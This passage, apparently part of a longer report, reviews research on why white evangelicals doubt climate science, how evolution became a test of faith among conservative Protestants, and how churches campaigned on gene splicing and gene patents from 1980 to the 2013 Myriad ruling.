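Evangelicals put great weight on personal conversion, and the sociologists Emerson and Smith (2000) argued that this leads them to look for individual solutions to social problems. On this view, a city reduces crime by changing people's hearts rather than its housing policy. Slowing climate change requires collective action, because one driver who buys a smaller car has no measurable effect on the temperature.

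Veldman and colleagues judged the evidence for this explanation clearer than for any other except politics. Smith and Leiserowitz (2013) found that evangelicals with a more individualistic outlook were less likely to support national climate policies, and several interview studies found similar views. In Alper's survey, 56% of evangelicals thought it extremely or very likely that the country would overreact to climate change with unnecessary environmental rules, twice the share among people with no religion. Two-thirds of evangelicals said that stricter environmental laws cost too many jobs and hurt the economy. On PRRI's 0-to-1 scale of support for climate policies, white evangelicals scored 0.41 and were the only major religious group below 0.5.

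These findings explain opposition to climate laws better than they explain doubt about the science. A person can accept that burning coal warms the planet and still reject a federal cap on emissions. Some people do move from opposing the laws to doubting the science. Barrett Duke of the Southern Baptists' ethics agency may have done so, as his worries about the cost of the remedy came with growing doubts about what causes warming.

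This preference is also hard to distinguish from ordinary economic conservatism. An evangelical who distrusts a federal programme may have learned that distrust in church, from the Republican Party or from both. Veldman and colleagues found only one study of religion and the environment that measured economic ideology, and it did not focus on climate change. A strictly religious individualism would also lead people to treat their own emissions as a matter of conscience, but Alper reports that only 8% of religious Americans say it is morally wrong to drive a car with poor gas mileage.

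### Similar theology, different conclusions

Theology alone doesn't explain evangelical doubt about climate change, because people can share the theology without sharing the doubt. PRRI's 2023 survey asked white evangelicals and Black Protestants the same questions.

| Share who agree | White evangelical Protestants | Black Protestants |
|---|---|---|
| Humans are the main cause of climate change | 31% | 59% |
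| Recent natural disasters are evidence of the end times | 62% | 73% |
| God would not allow humans to destroy the earth | 35% | 46% |
| Being good stewards of the earth, as God asks, is a very or extremely important reason to protect it | 80% | 80% |

Black Protestants were more likely to hold both of the beliefs that supposedly lead to doubt, but they were also almost twice as likely to accept that humans are causing climate change. Similarly, Alper found that 68% of members of historically Black churches called climate change an extremely or very serious problem, compared with 34% of evangelicals.

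Not all Black Protestants are evangelicals, so this comparison is loose. The National Surveys on Energy and Environment allow a closer one, because their interviewers asked Protestants of every race whether they were evangelical. Veldman and colleagues used these surveys to compare white evangelicals with evangelicals of colour, about two-thirds of whom were Black. Between 2008 and 2019 evangelicals of colour were consistently more likely to accept that humans were warming the planet, but the difference was statistically significant in only 7 of the 20 rounds. Wong (2018) found that 27% of white evangelicals rejected federal action on climate change, compared with about a tenth of Black, Latino and Asian American evangelicals.

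Politics probably explains part of this. Evangelicals of colour are less conservative than white evangelicals on many issues, though usually more conservative than other members of their own ethnic group. Peifer and colleagues (2014) interviewed Black and white evangelicals and found that politics was a barrier to concern only among the white ones. Axios' *Religious Americans worried about climate change are diverse* (2022) offers another reason: climate change affects some communities more severely than others. Black churchgoers may also hear a different message from their leaders. Up to 15,000 leaders in the Black Church signed a statement calling climate change one of the greatest public health challenges of the time, but a few prominent Black conservatives, such as Harry Jackson Jr., linked their faith to scepticism.

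Defenders of the theological account can reply that the same belief may have different effects in different churches. "God is in control" might comfort one congregation after a flood and persuade another that no flood is coming. The comparison does not rule this out, but it does mean the belief alone is not enough to produce doubt.

Views on climate change also differ by age. Kennedy and Pula found that about four in ten Republicans under 30 accepted the human cause of warming, compared with 8% of those aged 65 and over. Evangelicals may be similarly divided. In an older study by Smith and Johnson (2010), 40% of young evangelicals and 23% of older ones strongly agreed that climate change would have disastrous effects. That study did not separate respondents by race, and younger evangelicals are much less likely to be white. Part of the age gap may therefore reflect the movement's changing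 racial makeup rather than a generational change in views.

### Why religious reasons came and went

The National Surveys on Energy and Environment found sharp swings between 2010 and 2019 in the share of white evangelical sceptics who gave religious reasons for their doubt. Interviewers asked everyone who saw no solid evidence of warming to give the main reason for that view in their own words. The researchers counted an answer as religious if it mentioned something like God controlling the weather.

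A believer always has several possible reasons to doubt climate science, and leaders could produce such swings by changing which one comes to mind first.

Chance could also explain the rises and falls. The question went only to white evangelicals who denied that the earth was warming, a small part of any national sample. If a survey round included 60 such people, and a quarter of all such sceptics would give a religious reason, the result could easily be between 14% and 36%. Veldman and colleagues also did not match the rises and falls to particular broadcasts or campaigns.

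If leaders have this influence, most of it probably does not come through sermons. Alper found that 70% of Americans who attended services at least once or twice a month heard little or nothing about climate change from the pulpit. This fits Veldman's account, in which the doubt came largely from Christian radio and television. Members may also misjudge their own clergy. Researchers writing in the National Catholic Reporter found that churchgoers thought about half of Christian leaders denied that humans cause climate change, when the real share was closer to one in ten. Evangelical clergy seem to be an exception, as Baptist News Global compared a survey of clergy with PRRI's figures and concluded that evangelical ministers were more likely than their members to deny the human cause.

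PRRI's surveys give another reason to doubt that doctrine drives opinion. From 2014 to 2023, the share of white evangelicals who saw recent disasters as a sign of the end times fell from 77% to 62%, and the share who thought God would not allow humans to destroy the earth fell from 45% to 35%. If these beliefs were holding back concern, concern should have grown as they became less common, but fewer white evangelicals called climate change a crisis in 2023 than in 2014.

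### Does expecting the end make people care less?

Many evangelicals believe that Jesus will return to earth and end the present age, and some expect this within their lifetime. Commentators have long supposed that such people see no point in protecting the distant future. Barker and Bearce (2012) tested the idea that people who expect the world to end soon have less reason to accept costs today for benefits that will arrive decades later. They found that believing in Jesus's return reduced support for government action on climate change by 12 to 20%. When Veldman and colleagues wrote their review, this was the only quantitative climate study that had tested the idea directly.

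Barker and Bearce measured end-times belief by whether people thought Jesus would return "someday", which a Christian can believe without expecting it for another thousand years. They found that people with this belief were less supportive of action on climate change, but this is weak evidence that a short time horizon was the reason.

Chaudoin, Smith and Urpelainen (2014) found that evangelicals were less supportive than other Americans of international climate policy but equally supportive of domestic policy. The belief that the future is too short to be worth protecting does not explain this well, since people who held it should have rejected both. Chaudoin and colleagues suggested instead that evangelicals feared a climate treaty as a step towards the single world government that many of them expect to take power as the end of the world approaches. But conservatives who distrust the United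 Nations for purely political reasons might give the same answers, so end-times belief may not be needed to explain them. In much of the other research, moreover, evangelicals are less supportive of domestic action too.

Interviewers met hardly anyone who said that climate change didn't matter because the end was near. Some evangelicals instead saw climate change as a story about the end of the world that secular people had invented to compete with the Christian one. Others thought that humans could not cause a catastrophe on that scale because God decides when and how the world ends. Both groups doubted that the danger was real, whereas Barker and Bearce had imagined believers who accepted the danger but were unconcerned by it.

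Evidence since then is mixed, according to a literature review in *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*. It cites a study of mostly young evangelical students who saw the apocalypse more as a renewal of the earth than as its destruction. People who expect renewal might treat the present world as worth looking after.

### Who ends the world, and when

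Billet, White and colleagues (2026) thought earlier research was wrong to treat end-times belief as a single thing. For *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive*, they developed a questionnaire through six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada. It measures five dimensions: how close the end feels, whether humans will cause it, whether God or another supernatural force will cause it, how much personal control someone feels over it, and whether it will be good or bad. A person can score high on several at once, for example by expecting God to end the world through a war that humans start.

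The team then surveyed 1,409 American adults: Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that the researchers randomly assigned each person one of five kinds of global risk (economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological). Participants rated how severe the risk was, how much of it they could tolerate, and whether they would support extreme action against it. *Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) lists the extreme actions as spending 10% of the country's economic output on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order.

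In all, 28.9% expected the world to end in their lifetime. These people saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme action, the opposite of what we would expect from people with a short time horizon. People who thought humans would cause the end also saw the risks as more severe, while those who thought God would cause it were less willing to support extreme action. People who expected the end to be a good thing tolerated more risk, yet they also gave more support to extreme action. The researchers could not explain this, though people who look forward to a new world may be less troubled by the idea of overthrowing the old one.

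Evangelicals scored highest of the Christian groups on expecting the end soon, on believing God will cause it and on thinking it will be good, according to StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026). Among these beliefs, expecting the end soon goes with more alarm and more support for drastic measures, while believing God will cause it goes with less support. The result about God fits what interviewers heard. The result about expecting the end soon is evidence against Barker and Bearce's reasoning, although the two studies measured different things. Few people who would vote for a carbon tax would also support martial law, so Billet's findings may not apply to ordinary climate policy.

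End-of-world beliefs were still linked to how people judged risks after the researchers allowed for conservatism, neuroticism, religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking. These beliefs accounted for about 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, and 16% of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate. Political conservatism explained under 6% of the variation in end-of-world belief itself. StudyFinds contrasts this figure with the other two, but because it measures something different, it does not show that politics matters less than end-of-world belief in how people judge risks.

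Technological risk was one of the five categories, and DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) gives artificial intelligence (AI) and disinformation as examples of it. Billet told DW that people who expect the end in their lifetime tend to see AI, like climate change and pandemics, as a more severe threat. The results reported by the universities and the press combine all five kinds of risk. Only about 280 people would have answered about technology, and they may have been thinking of fake news rather than dangerous machines. So the study gives only a first hint of how religious Americans would respond to warnings about AI.

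The study randomly assigned which risk each participant read about, but it could not randomly assign beliefs about the end of the world, so its evidence about those beliefs is correlational. The same is true of nearly all quantitative studies of why evangelicals doubt climate change. Belief that God controls the end may make people less willing to act, or people who already dislike drastic government action may see God's control as a respectable reason to oppose it. A third influence, such as a favourite broadcaster, could produce both the belief and the reluctance to act. Adjusting for factors such as conservatism removes only the influences that researchers have thought of and measured well.

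A survey taken in 2006 would have shown that Barrett Duke opposed climate laws and doubted the science, but not which view came first. To find out, researchers would have to question the same people repeatedly over several years, or randomly vary what people hear and then measure what they think. Veldman and colleagues found surprisingly few such experiments on evangelicals and climate change.

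## How did evolution become a test of faith, and does doubt about it spread to other sciences?

Evangelicals turned against climate policy within a few years. Conservative Protestants have argued about evolution for more than a century, and many commentators think that dispute led to the one over climate. They argue that churchgoers who had learned to distrust biologists found it natural to distrust climate scientists too.

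### Conservative Protestants who accepted evolution

Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. His leading American supporter, the Harvard botanist Asa Gray, was an orthodox Protestant who thought God could work through natural selection, the process by which traits that help creatures survive and breed become more common. Benjamin Warfield of Princeton Seminary, the best-known American defender of the doctrine that the Bible contains no errors, held that a Christian could accept evolution if God directed it. Historians disagree about whether Warfield himself accepted it. David Livingstone and Mark Noll describe him as an evolutionist, while Fred Zaspel thinks he remained unconvinced. Either way, he did not make the question a test of orthodoxy.

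Not all early fundamentalists rejected evolution. The oil magnate Lyman Stewart paid for *The Fundamentals* (1910–15), the pamphlets that gave fundamentalism its name, as Veldman and colleagues recount. Some contributors attacked Darwin, but another, the Scottish theologian James Orr, wrote that people were coming to recognise evolution as a new name for creation.

Ronald Numbers, a historian of science, found in *The Creationists* (1992) that even Protestants who rejected evolution usually accepted that the earth was very old. Some read the "days" of Genesis as long ages. Others put a gap of unknown length between the first two verses, as the notes in the popular Scofield Reference Bible (1909) did. This evidence comes mostly from theologians, scientists and campaigners, because nobody was polling ordinary churchgoers. Many churchgoers may have disliked the idea of having animal ancestors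 long before their leaders campaigned against it.

### Bryan's moral case and the Scopes trial

William Jennings Bryan, three times the Democratic candidate for president, made evolution a political issue in the early 1920s. He was a progressive who had resigned as secretary of state in 1915 because he feared that President Wilson's policy would lead to war with Germany. In 1917 the American biologist Vernon Kellogg reported in *Headquarters Nights* that German officers had justified the war to him as a struggle for survival between nations. Bryan took this as proof that Darwinism taught the strong to crush the weak.

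Bryan also worried that children were losing their faith. A survey by the psychologist James Leuba, published in 1916, suggested that students lost their faith during college and that more than half of scientists did not believe in a God who answers prayers. Bryan thought it unjust that Christian parents had to pay taxes for schools that undermined their children's religion. He also objected to eugenics, the programme of improving humanity by controlling who has children, and warned that a self-appointed elite would direct everyone else's mating. The biology textbook at the centre of the Scopes trial recommended eugenics.

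Bryan had a fair complaint about what some biologists were recommending, but he used it to argue against the claim that humans share ancestors with apes, which could be true however German officers interpreted it. He was less strict in private. Shortly before the trial, he told the physician Howard Kelly that he had no objection to evolution before man, but that conceding it would give his opponents an argument.

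In 1925 Tennessee made it a crime for public schools to teach that humans descended from lower animals. John Scopes, a teacher in Dayton, agreed to stand trial so that the American Civil Liberties Union could challenge the law. William Jennings Bryan joined the prosecution and let the defence lawyer, Clarence Darrow, question him about the Bible. The jury convicted Scopes, and the judge fined him $100. Tennessee's supreme court threw out the conviction in 1927 because the jury should have set the fine.

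Veldman and colleagues call the Scopes trial a "spectacular public defeat" that fixed the fundamentalists' image as rural and ignorant. Edward Larson argued in *Summer for the Gods* (1997) that this view of the trial mostly came later, from popular histories and the 1955 play *Inherit the Wind*, and that both sides claimed victory at the time. Later events in the South support Larson, as Mississippi and Arkansas passed their own bans on teaching evolution and publishers cut the subject from school textbooks.

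Under Darrow's questioning, Bryan said that the days of creation might have been long periods. Many fundamentalists in 1925 agreed with him, but many of their grandchildren would have considered that view a surrender.

### *The Genesis Flood*

In 1961 John Whitcomb, who taught the Old Testament at a small seminary in Indiana, and Henry Morris, a hydraulic engineer, published *The Genesis Flood*. They argued that God made the world in six ordinary days, only thousands of years ago, and that Noah's flood laid down most of the rocks that contain fossils. The historian Ronald Numbers, who was raised as an Adventist, traced the argument to George McCready Price, a self-taught geologist and Seventh-day Adventist who wanted to defend the visions of Ellen White, a founder of his church. Evangelicals distrusted Adventists, so Whitcomb and Morris played down their debt to Price.

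Young-earth creationists don't accept that their view is a modern invention. Terry Mortenson's *The Great Turning Point* (2004) describes British writers who defended a recent creation and a worldwide flood in the early nineteenth century, before Darwin. He is right that the belief is old, since most Christians had once taken it for granted. Numbers's point still holds for the American movement, whose leaders had largely given up belief in a young earth before returning to it. Carl Weinberg's *Red Dynamite* (2021) gave politics a larger role than Numbers did and stressed the creationists' claim that evolution led to communism and immorality.

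The book's timing helped it. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, the federal government paid for new biology textbooks that made evolution central again, and parents who objected could now cite a book with footnotes. In 1963 Morris and others founded the Creation Research Society, which required members to sign a statement of belief.

For most believers the test is less formal. *Accepting Evolution Means You Can’t Believe in God*, a study of college biology students, cites research showing that a Christian's views on creation can affect whether fellow church members accept them. It also cites several studies in which the beliefs of family and church members were among the best predictors of a person's own view. We would expect this from identity-protective cognition.

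### What happens when a poll offers God as an option

The share of evangelicals who say they reject evolution depends heavily on how pollsters ask. For more than a decade, Pew Research Center usually asked first whether humans had evolved or had always existed in their present form, then asked only those who said "evolved" whether God had guided the process. Someone who believed that God had made humans through evolution had to choose "evolved" before hearing any mention of God.

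Pew Research Center's *How highly religious Americans view evolution depends on how they're asked* (2019) describes an experiment in which some respondents, chosen at random, got one question with three answers: humans evolved without God, humans evolved through processes that God guided or allowed, or humans have always existed as they are. Others got a two-step version. In the two-step version, 66% of white evangelicals said that humans had always existed in their present form and 32% said that humans had evolved, the latter figure as reported by The Christian Post. In the one-question version, 62% said that humans had evolved. The share of Black Protestants who said that humans had always existed in their present form was 59% in the two-step version and 27% in the one-question version. Among people with no religion, the wording made almost no difference, with 87% accepting evolution in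 one version and 88% in the other.

Respondents were assigned a version at random, so the wording must have caused the gap. Pew's researchers suggest that some believers are reluctant to accept evolution if it seems to put them on the secular side of a cultural divide. In an earlier experiment, in 2006, Pew asked half of its respondents whether they believed in God before asking them about evolution, and it made no difference to their answers. So letting people affirm their faith first was not enough, and answers changed only when a single option combined God with evolution.

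The 62% of white evangelicals who said that humans had evolved don't necessarily agree with biologists on every point. Nearly all of them also gave God a role, and "guided or allowed" covers anything from a God who set natural laws going to one who arranged each mutation. Some people who had never thought much about the subject may also have picked the middle answer because it looked like a compromise. Even so, the two-step question had counted many people as creationists who don't insist on creationism.

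Not knowing what scientists think explains little of the remaining doubt. In the same survey, 68% of white evangelicals said that most biologists accept human evolution. Since 66% gave the creationist answer in the two-step version, at least a third of white evangelicals must have been ready to reject a view they knew most biologists held.

Human ancestry seems to be the main obstacle, as it was for Bryan. In 2013 Pew found that 41% of white evangelicals accepted that animals had evolved, but only 27% accepted evolution when the question was about humans. Pew now uses the three-answer question in much of its American polling. The National Center for Science Education, which defends the teaching of evolution, gives the 2023–24 results in *Vast majority of Americans accept human evolution, new survey finds*: 47% of adults said that humans evolved with God's guidance or permission, 33% that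 they evolved without God, and 17% that they have always existed in their present form.

### Francis Collins and the biology classroom

Francis Collins, the geneticist who led the Human Genome Project, set out to persuade evangelicals that they could hold the middle position. He was an atheist until he became a Christian in his twenties. In *The Language of God* (2006), he argues that the genetic evidence for common ancestry shows how God created life. In 2007 he founded BioLogos, which makes the same case to churches and Christian colleges.

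Evangelicals who joined him sometimes faced consequences. In 2010 the Old Testament scholar Bruce Waltke resigned from Reformed Theological Seminary after BioLogos posted a video in which he warned that the church risked becoming a cult if it denied overwhelming evidence for evolution. Christian colleges face similar pressure. Nelson, a journalism professor at Point Loma Nazarene University in San Diego, wrote in the Christian Century that a planned class discussion of evolution there risked losing donors' support and drawing attacks from conservative media.

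Researchers have tested Collins's approach on students. Elizabeth Barnes and Sara Brownell, who study biology teaching, suspected that many students think evolution rules out God. *Accepting Evolution Means You Can’t Believe in God* supports this. When researchers asked 1,081 students at one university which religious ideas a person would have to give up to accept evolution, about half wrote that the person could not believe in God or religion. In a second survey, of 1,898 students in eight states, 56.5% chose the view that evolution is atheistic, although they could have chosen the view that it takes no position on God. Less religious students were as likely as religious ones to write that evolution is atheistic. But among the most religious students, those who held this view accepted evolution less and felt less comfortable learning about it.

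Barnes, Elser and Brownell (2017), in *Impact of a Short Evolution Module on Students' Perceived Conflict*, tried to correct the idea that religion and evolution conflict. They added discussion of how the two could be compatible to a two-week module in an introductory course, and the number of students who saw a conflict fell by half. They compared answers before and after the module, without a control group, and some students may have given the answer they knew the teacher wanted. Truong, Barnes and Brownell (2018), in *Can Six Minutes of Culturally Competent Evolution Education*, cut the material to six minutes and asked students what had helped. Students said, among other things, that the instructor had respected different views and had not forced them to accept evolution.

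Evangelical students were harder to convince. Barnes, Werner and Brownell (2020), in *Differential Impacts of Religious Cultural Competence on Students' Perceived Conflict with Evolution*, studied a genetics course at an evangelical university. The instructor was a religious scientist who accepts evolution, and the students read *The Language of God*. Of the students who initially saw a conflict between their beliefs and evolution, 31% moved towards the scientific view. The researchers attributed the others' resistance to their strong commitment to reading the Bible literally. *Role models, compatibility, and knowledge lead to increased evolution acceptance*, a study of 327 students at religious institutions, found at least small gains at every school, though not all were statistically significant.

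The largest study, *Conflict reducing practices in evolution education* (Aini, Supriya and colleagues, 2024), found only small effects. The researchers surveyed 6,719 students in 55 courses across 14 states before and after they learned about evolution. They asked whether the instructor had given examples of religious people who accept evolution, and whether students had felt free to make up their own minds. Highly religious Christians who noticed more such examples ended the course slightly more accepting of human evolution. The gain was 0.04 points on a five-point scale for each unit on the measure of what students had noticed, so a five-unit difference would go with only 0.2 points. Feeling free to decide had twice the effect, and it helped students of every religious background and none.

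Aini and colleagues did not assign students to different kinds of teaching, so the cause may partly run the other way, with students who were coming to accept evolution remembering their instructors as more respectful. The researchers accounted for students' initial beliefs and understanding, and in six courses they checked students' reports against recordings and course materials, which mostly agreed. Few biology instructors may be able to act as role models, since only about a quarter of biologists are religious, and many at secular universities told earlier researchers they were unwilling to try such methods.

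### Testing whether doubt spreads

If creationism taught people to distrust science in general, people who reject evolution should also be more likely to reject climate science. Ecklund, Scheitle and Peifer (2016) tested this in *Examining Links Between Religion, Evolution Views, and Climate Change Skepticism* with a national survey of 9,636 people, and found only a modest association between the two kinds of doubt. Veldman and colleagues report that the association was no longer statistically significant after the analysis took other explanations into account. Religion accounted for almost all of what the researchers could explain about doubt over evolution, while political conservatism was the most important factor in doubt over climate change.

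Mccaig (2016) reports in *Evangelicals are more skeptical of evolution than of climate change* that almost 70% of evangelicals said evolution was probably or definitely false, but only 28% said that the climate was not changing or that humans had no part in it. So even if every climate doubter also rejected evolution, about six in ten of those who rejected evolution did not doubt that humans affect the climate. The evolution question seems to have been about natural evolution, so the 70% may include some people who believe that God guided the process.

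The views of Black Protestants are another reason to doubt that skepticism about evolution spreads to other sciences. In Pew's two-step question, they rejected human evolution almost as often as white evangelicals did, yet they accept human-caused climate change almost twice as often. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that conservatives who followed the news more closely were more doubtful about climate change but no more doubtful about evolution. What political leaders are currently saying seems to affect doubt about climate change but not views on evolution.

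Ecklund's analysis adjusted for people's confidence in science. If creationist teaching lowers that confidence, the adjustment hides part of the spillover, just as adjusting for party can hide part of religion's influence. The data also came from a single survey, which cannot detect a change that took forty years.

Several historians believe that doubt about evolution spread to other sciences. Veldman and colleagues draw on work by Sheldon and Oreskes, who argued that the Republican Party's courtship of evangelicals from the 1980s brought conservative politicians into contact with creationists. Creationists were attacking the authority of professional scientists, and politicians won evangelical votes by signalling that they shared this distrust. Creationist organisations later campaigned against climate science. Alumkal, in *Seeing Red over Green Evangelicals*, likewise argues that climate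 denial drew on the suspicion of scientific elites that sustains creationism.

State laws support the historians' case. Louisiana in 2008 and Tennessee in 2012 passed laws that protect teachers who present criticisms of scientific theories, and both laws name evolution and global warming together. Legislators took a strategy developed against biology and applied it to climate science. But politicians and lobbyists make laws, so this is evidence that the habit of doubt spread among leaders and organisations. Ordinary evangelicals often expressed scepticism about science to interviewers, but seldom brought up evolution to explain it.

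Religion may not have been the main source of the distrust of science. Oreskes and Conway (2022), in *From Anti-Government to Anti-Science*, trace it to business leaders who opposed regulation and spent nearly a century encouraging hostility to government. They argue it took hold under President Reagan, as scientific evidence of environmental damage gave governments reasons to regulate. On this account, creationists were useful allies in a campaign that others had started for economic reasons. This explanation fits the timing of the climate dispute better than a slow spread of distrust from biology classes, because Republican belief in climate change fell sharply between 2007 and 2009, while beliefs about evolution were fairly stable.

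### Are the disputes about facts or morals?

In *Morals Not Knowledge* (2018), the sociologist John Evans, who also wrote the climate scepticism study with Feng, argues that scholars have misunderstood the conflict between religion and science. He distinguishes three kinds. Religion and science might be rival systems of knowledge, so that believers reject the scientific method itself. They might disagree about a particular fact, such as where humans came from. Or believers might accept scientists' facts but object to the morality they think scientists promote.

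Evans analysed survey data in the chapter *Empirical Tests of Knowledge and Belief Conflict for the Religious Public* (2018) and found no American religious group, including conservative Protestants, that rejects science as a way of knowing. Most Christian groups disagree with scientists to some degree about human origins, but this did not lead them to reject other scientific claims. In the release for *Highly religious Americans are less likely to see conflict* (2015), Pew researcher Funk similarly said that religion was strongly connected to people's views on only a handful of science topics.

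Evans's argument fits Bryan well, since Bryan cared more about war, eugenics and the schools than about fossils. It also fits the fundamentalists in Evans and Feng's work, who objected more to climate scientists' influence on policy than to their knowledge.

It fits young-earth creationists less well. Someone who believes that the earth is a few thousand years old must also reject geologists' dates for rocks and the 800,000-year record of temperatures and carbon dioxide that climate scientists reconstruct from Antarctic ice cores. Their doubt could spread by simple logic, without any general distrust of scientists. A national survey that groups these people with everyone who merely dislikes the idea of animal ancestors could easily hide this difference.

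## When did churches act early on biotechnology, and what came of it?

American religious leaders first asked the government to control gene splicing less than ten years after biologists began doing it. Darwin's theory, by comparison, was about sixty years old when William Jennings Bryan made it a political issue. When the religious leaders made their request, neither political party had a settled position on genetic engineering, and hardly anyone disputed the science. The leaders objected to what people might do with it, and John Evans thinks this is the most important kind of conflict between religion and science.

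### The letter to President Carter

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and join it to the DNA of another. Some of them feared that altered bacteria would escape and spread disease, and in 1974 they asked colleagues to put off certain experiments. After a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most federal medical research, issued safety rules through its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. The rules dealt with laboratory accidents, and nobody in government had the job of asking whether people should alter human genes, or for what purpose.

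On 16 June 1980 the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that the biologist Ananda Chakrabarty could patent a bacterium he had developed to break down oil. Four days later the leaders of the Synagogue Council of America, the United States Catholic Conference and the National Council of Churches, which represented many Protestants, wrote to President Carter. In their letter, which the President's Commission's *Splicing Life* (1982) reprints in full, they warned of "a new era of fundamental danger". They argued that a company can withdraw a harmful chemical but perhaps not a living thing that reproduces, and that some people would always want to "correct" others by genetic means. They didn't trust companies to put safety before profit. They wanted a body drawn from a broad range of society to advise the government, and they wanted Congress to rethink the patent laws, but they did not ask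 for a ban.

Carter's science adviser passed the request to an existing commission on medical ethics, which included doctors, lawyers and a rabbi from the Jewish Theological Seminary. The commission agreed that the religious leaders had found a gap, because no single agency was responsible for the subject and the committee meant to coordinate the agencies had become inactive. It then asked the three organisations to explain what was specifically theological about their concern.

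The scholars whom the organisations appointed expressed much less alarm than the letter did. They told the commission that human beings are in some sense co-creators with God, with a duty to use their abilities to relieve suffering and a responsibility for any harm that follows. None argued that gene splicing was wrong in itself. The commission's report, published in November 1982, called the fear of remaking human beings exaggerated and found no ethical reason to stop the treatments that doctors were planning. It advised closer scrutiny of genetic changes that children would inherit and of attempts to improve healthy people. It also proposed widening the NIH committee's work or creating a new commission, most of whose members could be non-scientists.

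The religious leaders got part of what they wanted. The NIH committee began to review proposals for human gene therapy, and in 1985 it said it would not consider any that altered eggs, sperm or embryos for the time being. It reviewed the first approved gene therapy trial before the trial started in 1990. The commission did not take up patents because it felt it had no basis for judging them. Congress did not act on them either, and in 1988 the Patent Office granted Harvard a patent on a mouse with an added cancer gene.

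It probably helped that the leaders had asked for a study, because a politician could agree to one without taking a side. Scientists had also been the first to warn about safety, so the letter did not look like an attack on them.

In June 1983 a broader group of religious leaders took a harder line, asking scientists never to try to alter human heredity (Hilts 1983, *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes*). The signatories included 22 Catholic bishops, the presiding bishop of the Episcopal Church, the president of the Southern Baptist Convention and Jerry Falwell, the best-known preacher of the Christian Right. They argued that once people began to engineer human traits there would be no logical place to stop. The activist Jeremy Rifkin, a long-standing critic of biotechnology, had organised the resolution, and he turned to the churches again in 1995.

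### The 1995 appeal against gene patents

By the mid-1990s companies were patenting human genes, typically by isolating a gene linked to a disease and claiming the exclusive right to use it in tests or treatments. Rifkin and a task force within the United Methodist Church planned a campaign against the practice, according to the Roanoke Times (1995). On 18 May 1995 they presented the Joint Appeal Against Human and Animal Patenting at a press conference in Washington. About 185 religious leaders had signed it, including 91 Catholic bishops, according to Friend in *An Introduction to Genes and Patents*. Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist leaders joined them.

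The statement was three sentences long and argued that God, not human beings, had created humans and animals, so nobody should patent them as inventions. Counterbalance's *Patenting Genes* records that Richard Land of the Southern Baptists went further and called the sale of human genetic material "a form of genetic slavery". Land's agency later tried to discourage a Southern Baptist declaration on climate change, but in 1995 he was willing to oppose a profitable industry alongside liberal Methodists and a left-wing activist.

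Land's own denomination also backed him. In June the messengers at the Southern Baptist Convention's annual meeting called for an immediate moratorium on patents for human and animal tissues and genes, while encouraging genetic research that helps cure disease. Land estimated that 95% of them voted for it and promised a grassroots campaign aimed at Congress, according to *Baptists start a call for patent moratorium* (1995) in the trade publication BioCentury.

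The appeal achieved nothing in Congress. No one had introduced a bill when it began, and in July politicians were still not paying attention to the issue, according to BioCentury's *No aiding and abetting* (1995). The industry's trade association had decided not to give the dispute more publicity. Its spokesmen replied politely that a patent is a temporary protection against competitors and doesn't make anyone the owner of a gene. They added that without patents nobody would pay to develop new drugs. The biotechnology companies had no need to attack the appeal's leaders in public, as opponents of the evangelical climate campaign did to its leaders, because existing law already favoured the companies.

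The coalition was also less united than its list of signatures suggested. BioCentury's *The potential for a bigger agenda* (1995) attributed part of the coalition's success in attracting signatures to ambiguous wording. Leaders who favoured genetic medicine could sign the same text as leaders who distrusted the whole field. Bishop Kenneth Carder of the United Methodist Church said that he objected to owning genes, not to how scientists used them, while Land described altering life forms as "a revolt against the sovereignty of God".

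In *Patenting Life* (First Things), the Lutheran theologian Ted Peters attacked the appeal's theology and its treatment of the law. He argued that Christians and Jews believe nature is God's creation but not sacred in itself, so they have no religious reason to leave it unaltered while people suffer from curable diseases. He also thought religious leaders were wasting their influence on patents when genetic tests might soon cause people to lose their health insurance. Peters was right that the appeal confused several issues, but the patent question had more substance than he claimed. In *Patented Genes* (Issues in Science and Technology), the philosopher Mark Sagoff pointed out that the Patent Office had been granting patents on natural substances that nobody had redesigned, including a protein on the surface of the AIDS virus. As a compromise, he suggested that Congress could give companies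 a temporary monopoly without calling them inventors, as it had done for plant breeders in 1930 and 1970.

The American Association for the Advancement of Science brought religious leaders, scientists and companies together three times in 1996 and 1997 to seek common ground. In *All on the Same Side*, Byers (2000), a participant who worked for the Catholic bishops, explains why the talks failed. The religious participants spent much of their time arguing with one another. Many bishops had signed the appeal, but their own committee on science thought it inadequate because it did not distinguish human from animal life. When participants wrote down their views, six opposed gene patents, three supported them outright and five accepted them with conditions. Both the opponents and the outright supporters included religious leaders and scientists.

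Byers concluded that the more varied such a group is, the less likely it is to agree on anything definite. The bishops' private meetings with scientists produced detailed publications, partly because everyone accepted that these would follow Catholic teaching. Byers also thought that churches do best with technologies on which they haven't yet taken a public position, because their representatives are still free to change their views. By 1996 both the churches and the companies had committed themselves to positions.

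The patents on natural genes were eventually struck down. In 2009 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) challenged Myriad Genetics' patents on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which mutations greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. The ACLU (2009) listed the ethics agencies of the Southern Baptists and the United Methodists among the supporters, alongside secular critics of biotechnology. The Southern Baptist Ethics & Religious Liberty Commission (2013) told the Supreme Court that the genetic code is a gift from God to all humanity, and cited the 1995 resolution. It also argued that Myriad's monopoly kept patients from getting a second opinion on their test results.

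The Alabama Baptist's *Supreme Court nixes human gene patents* reported that in June 2013 all nine justices ruled that a company cannot patent a natural stretch of DNA merely for isolating it. They still allowed patents on DNA that scientists make in the laboratory. The outcome was close to what Carder had wanted, but the churches can claim little credit for it, because the ACLU brought the case and the justices relied on an old rule that nobody can patent a product of nature. The churches contributed an unusually wide range of supporters, and the Baptist brief shows that a resolution with no effect at the time can still be useful eighteen years later.

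### Embryos, cloning and an unusual alliance

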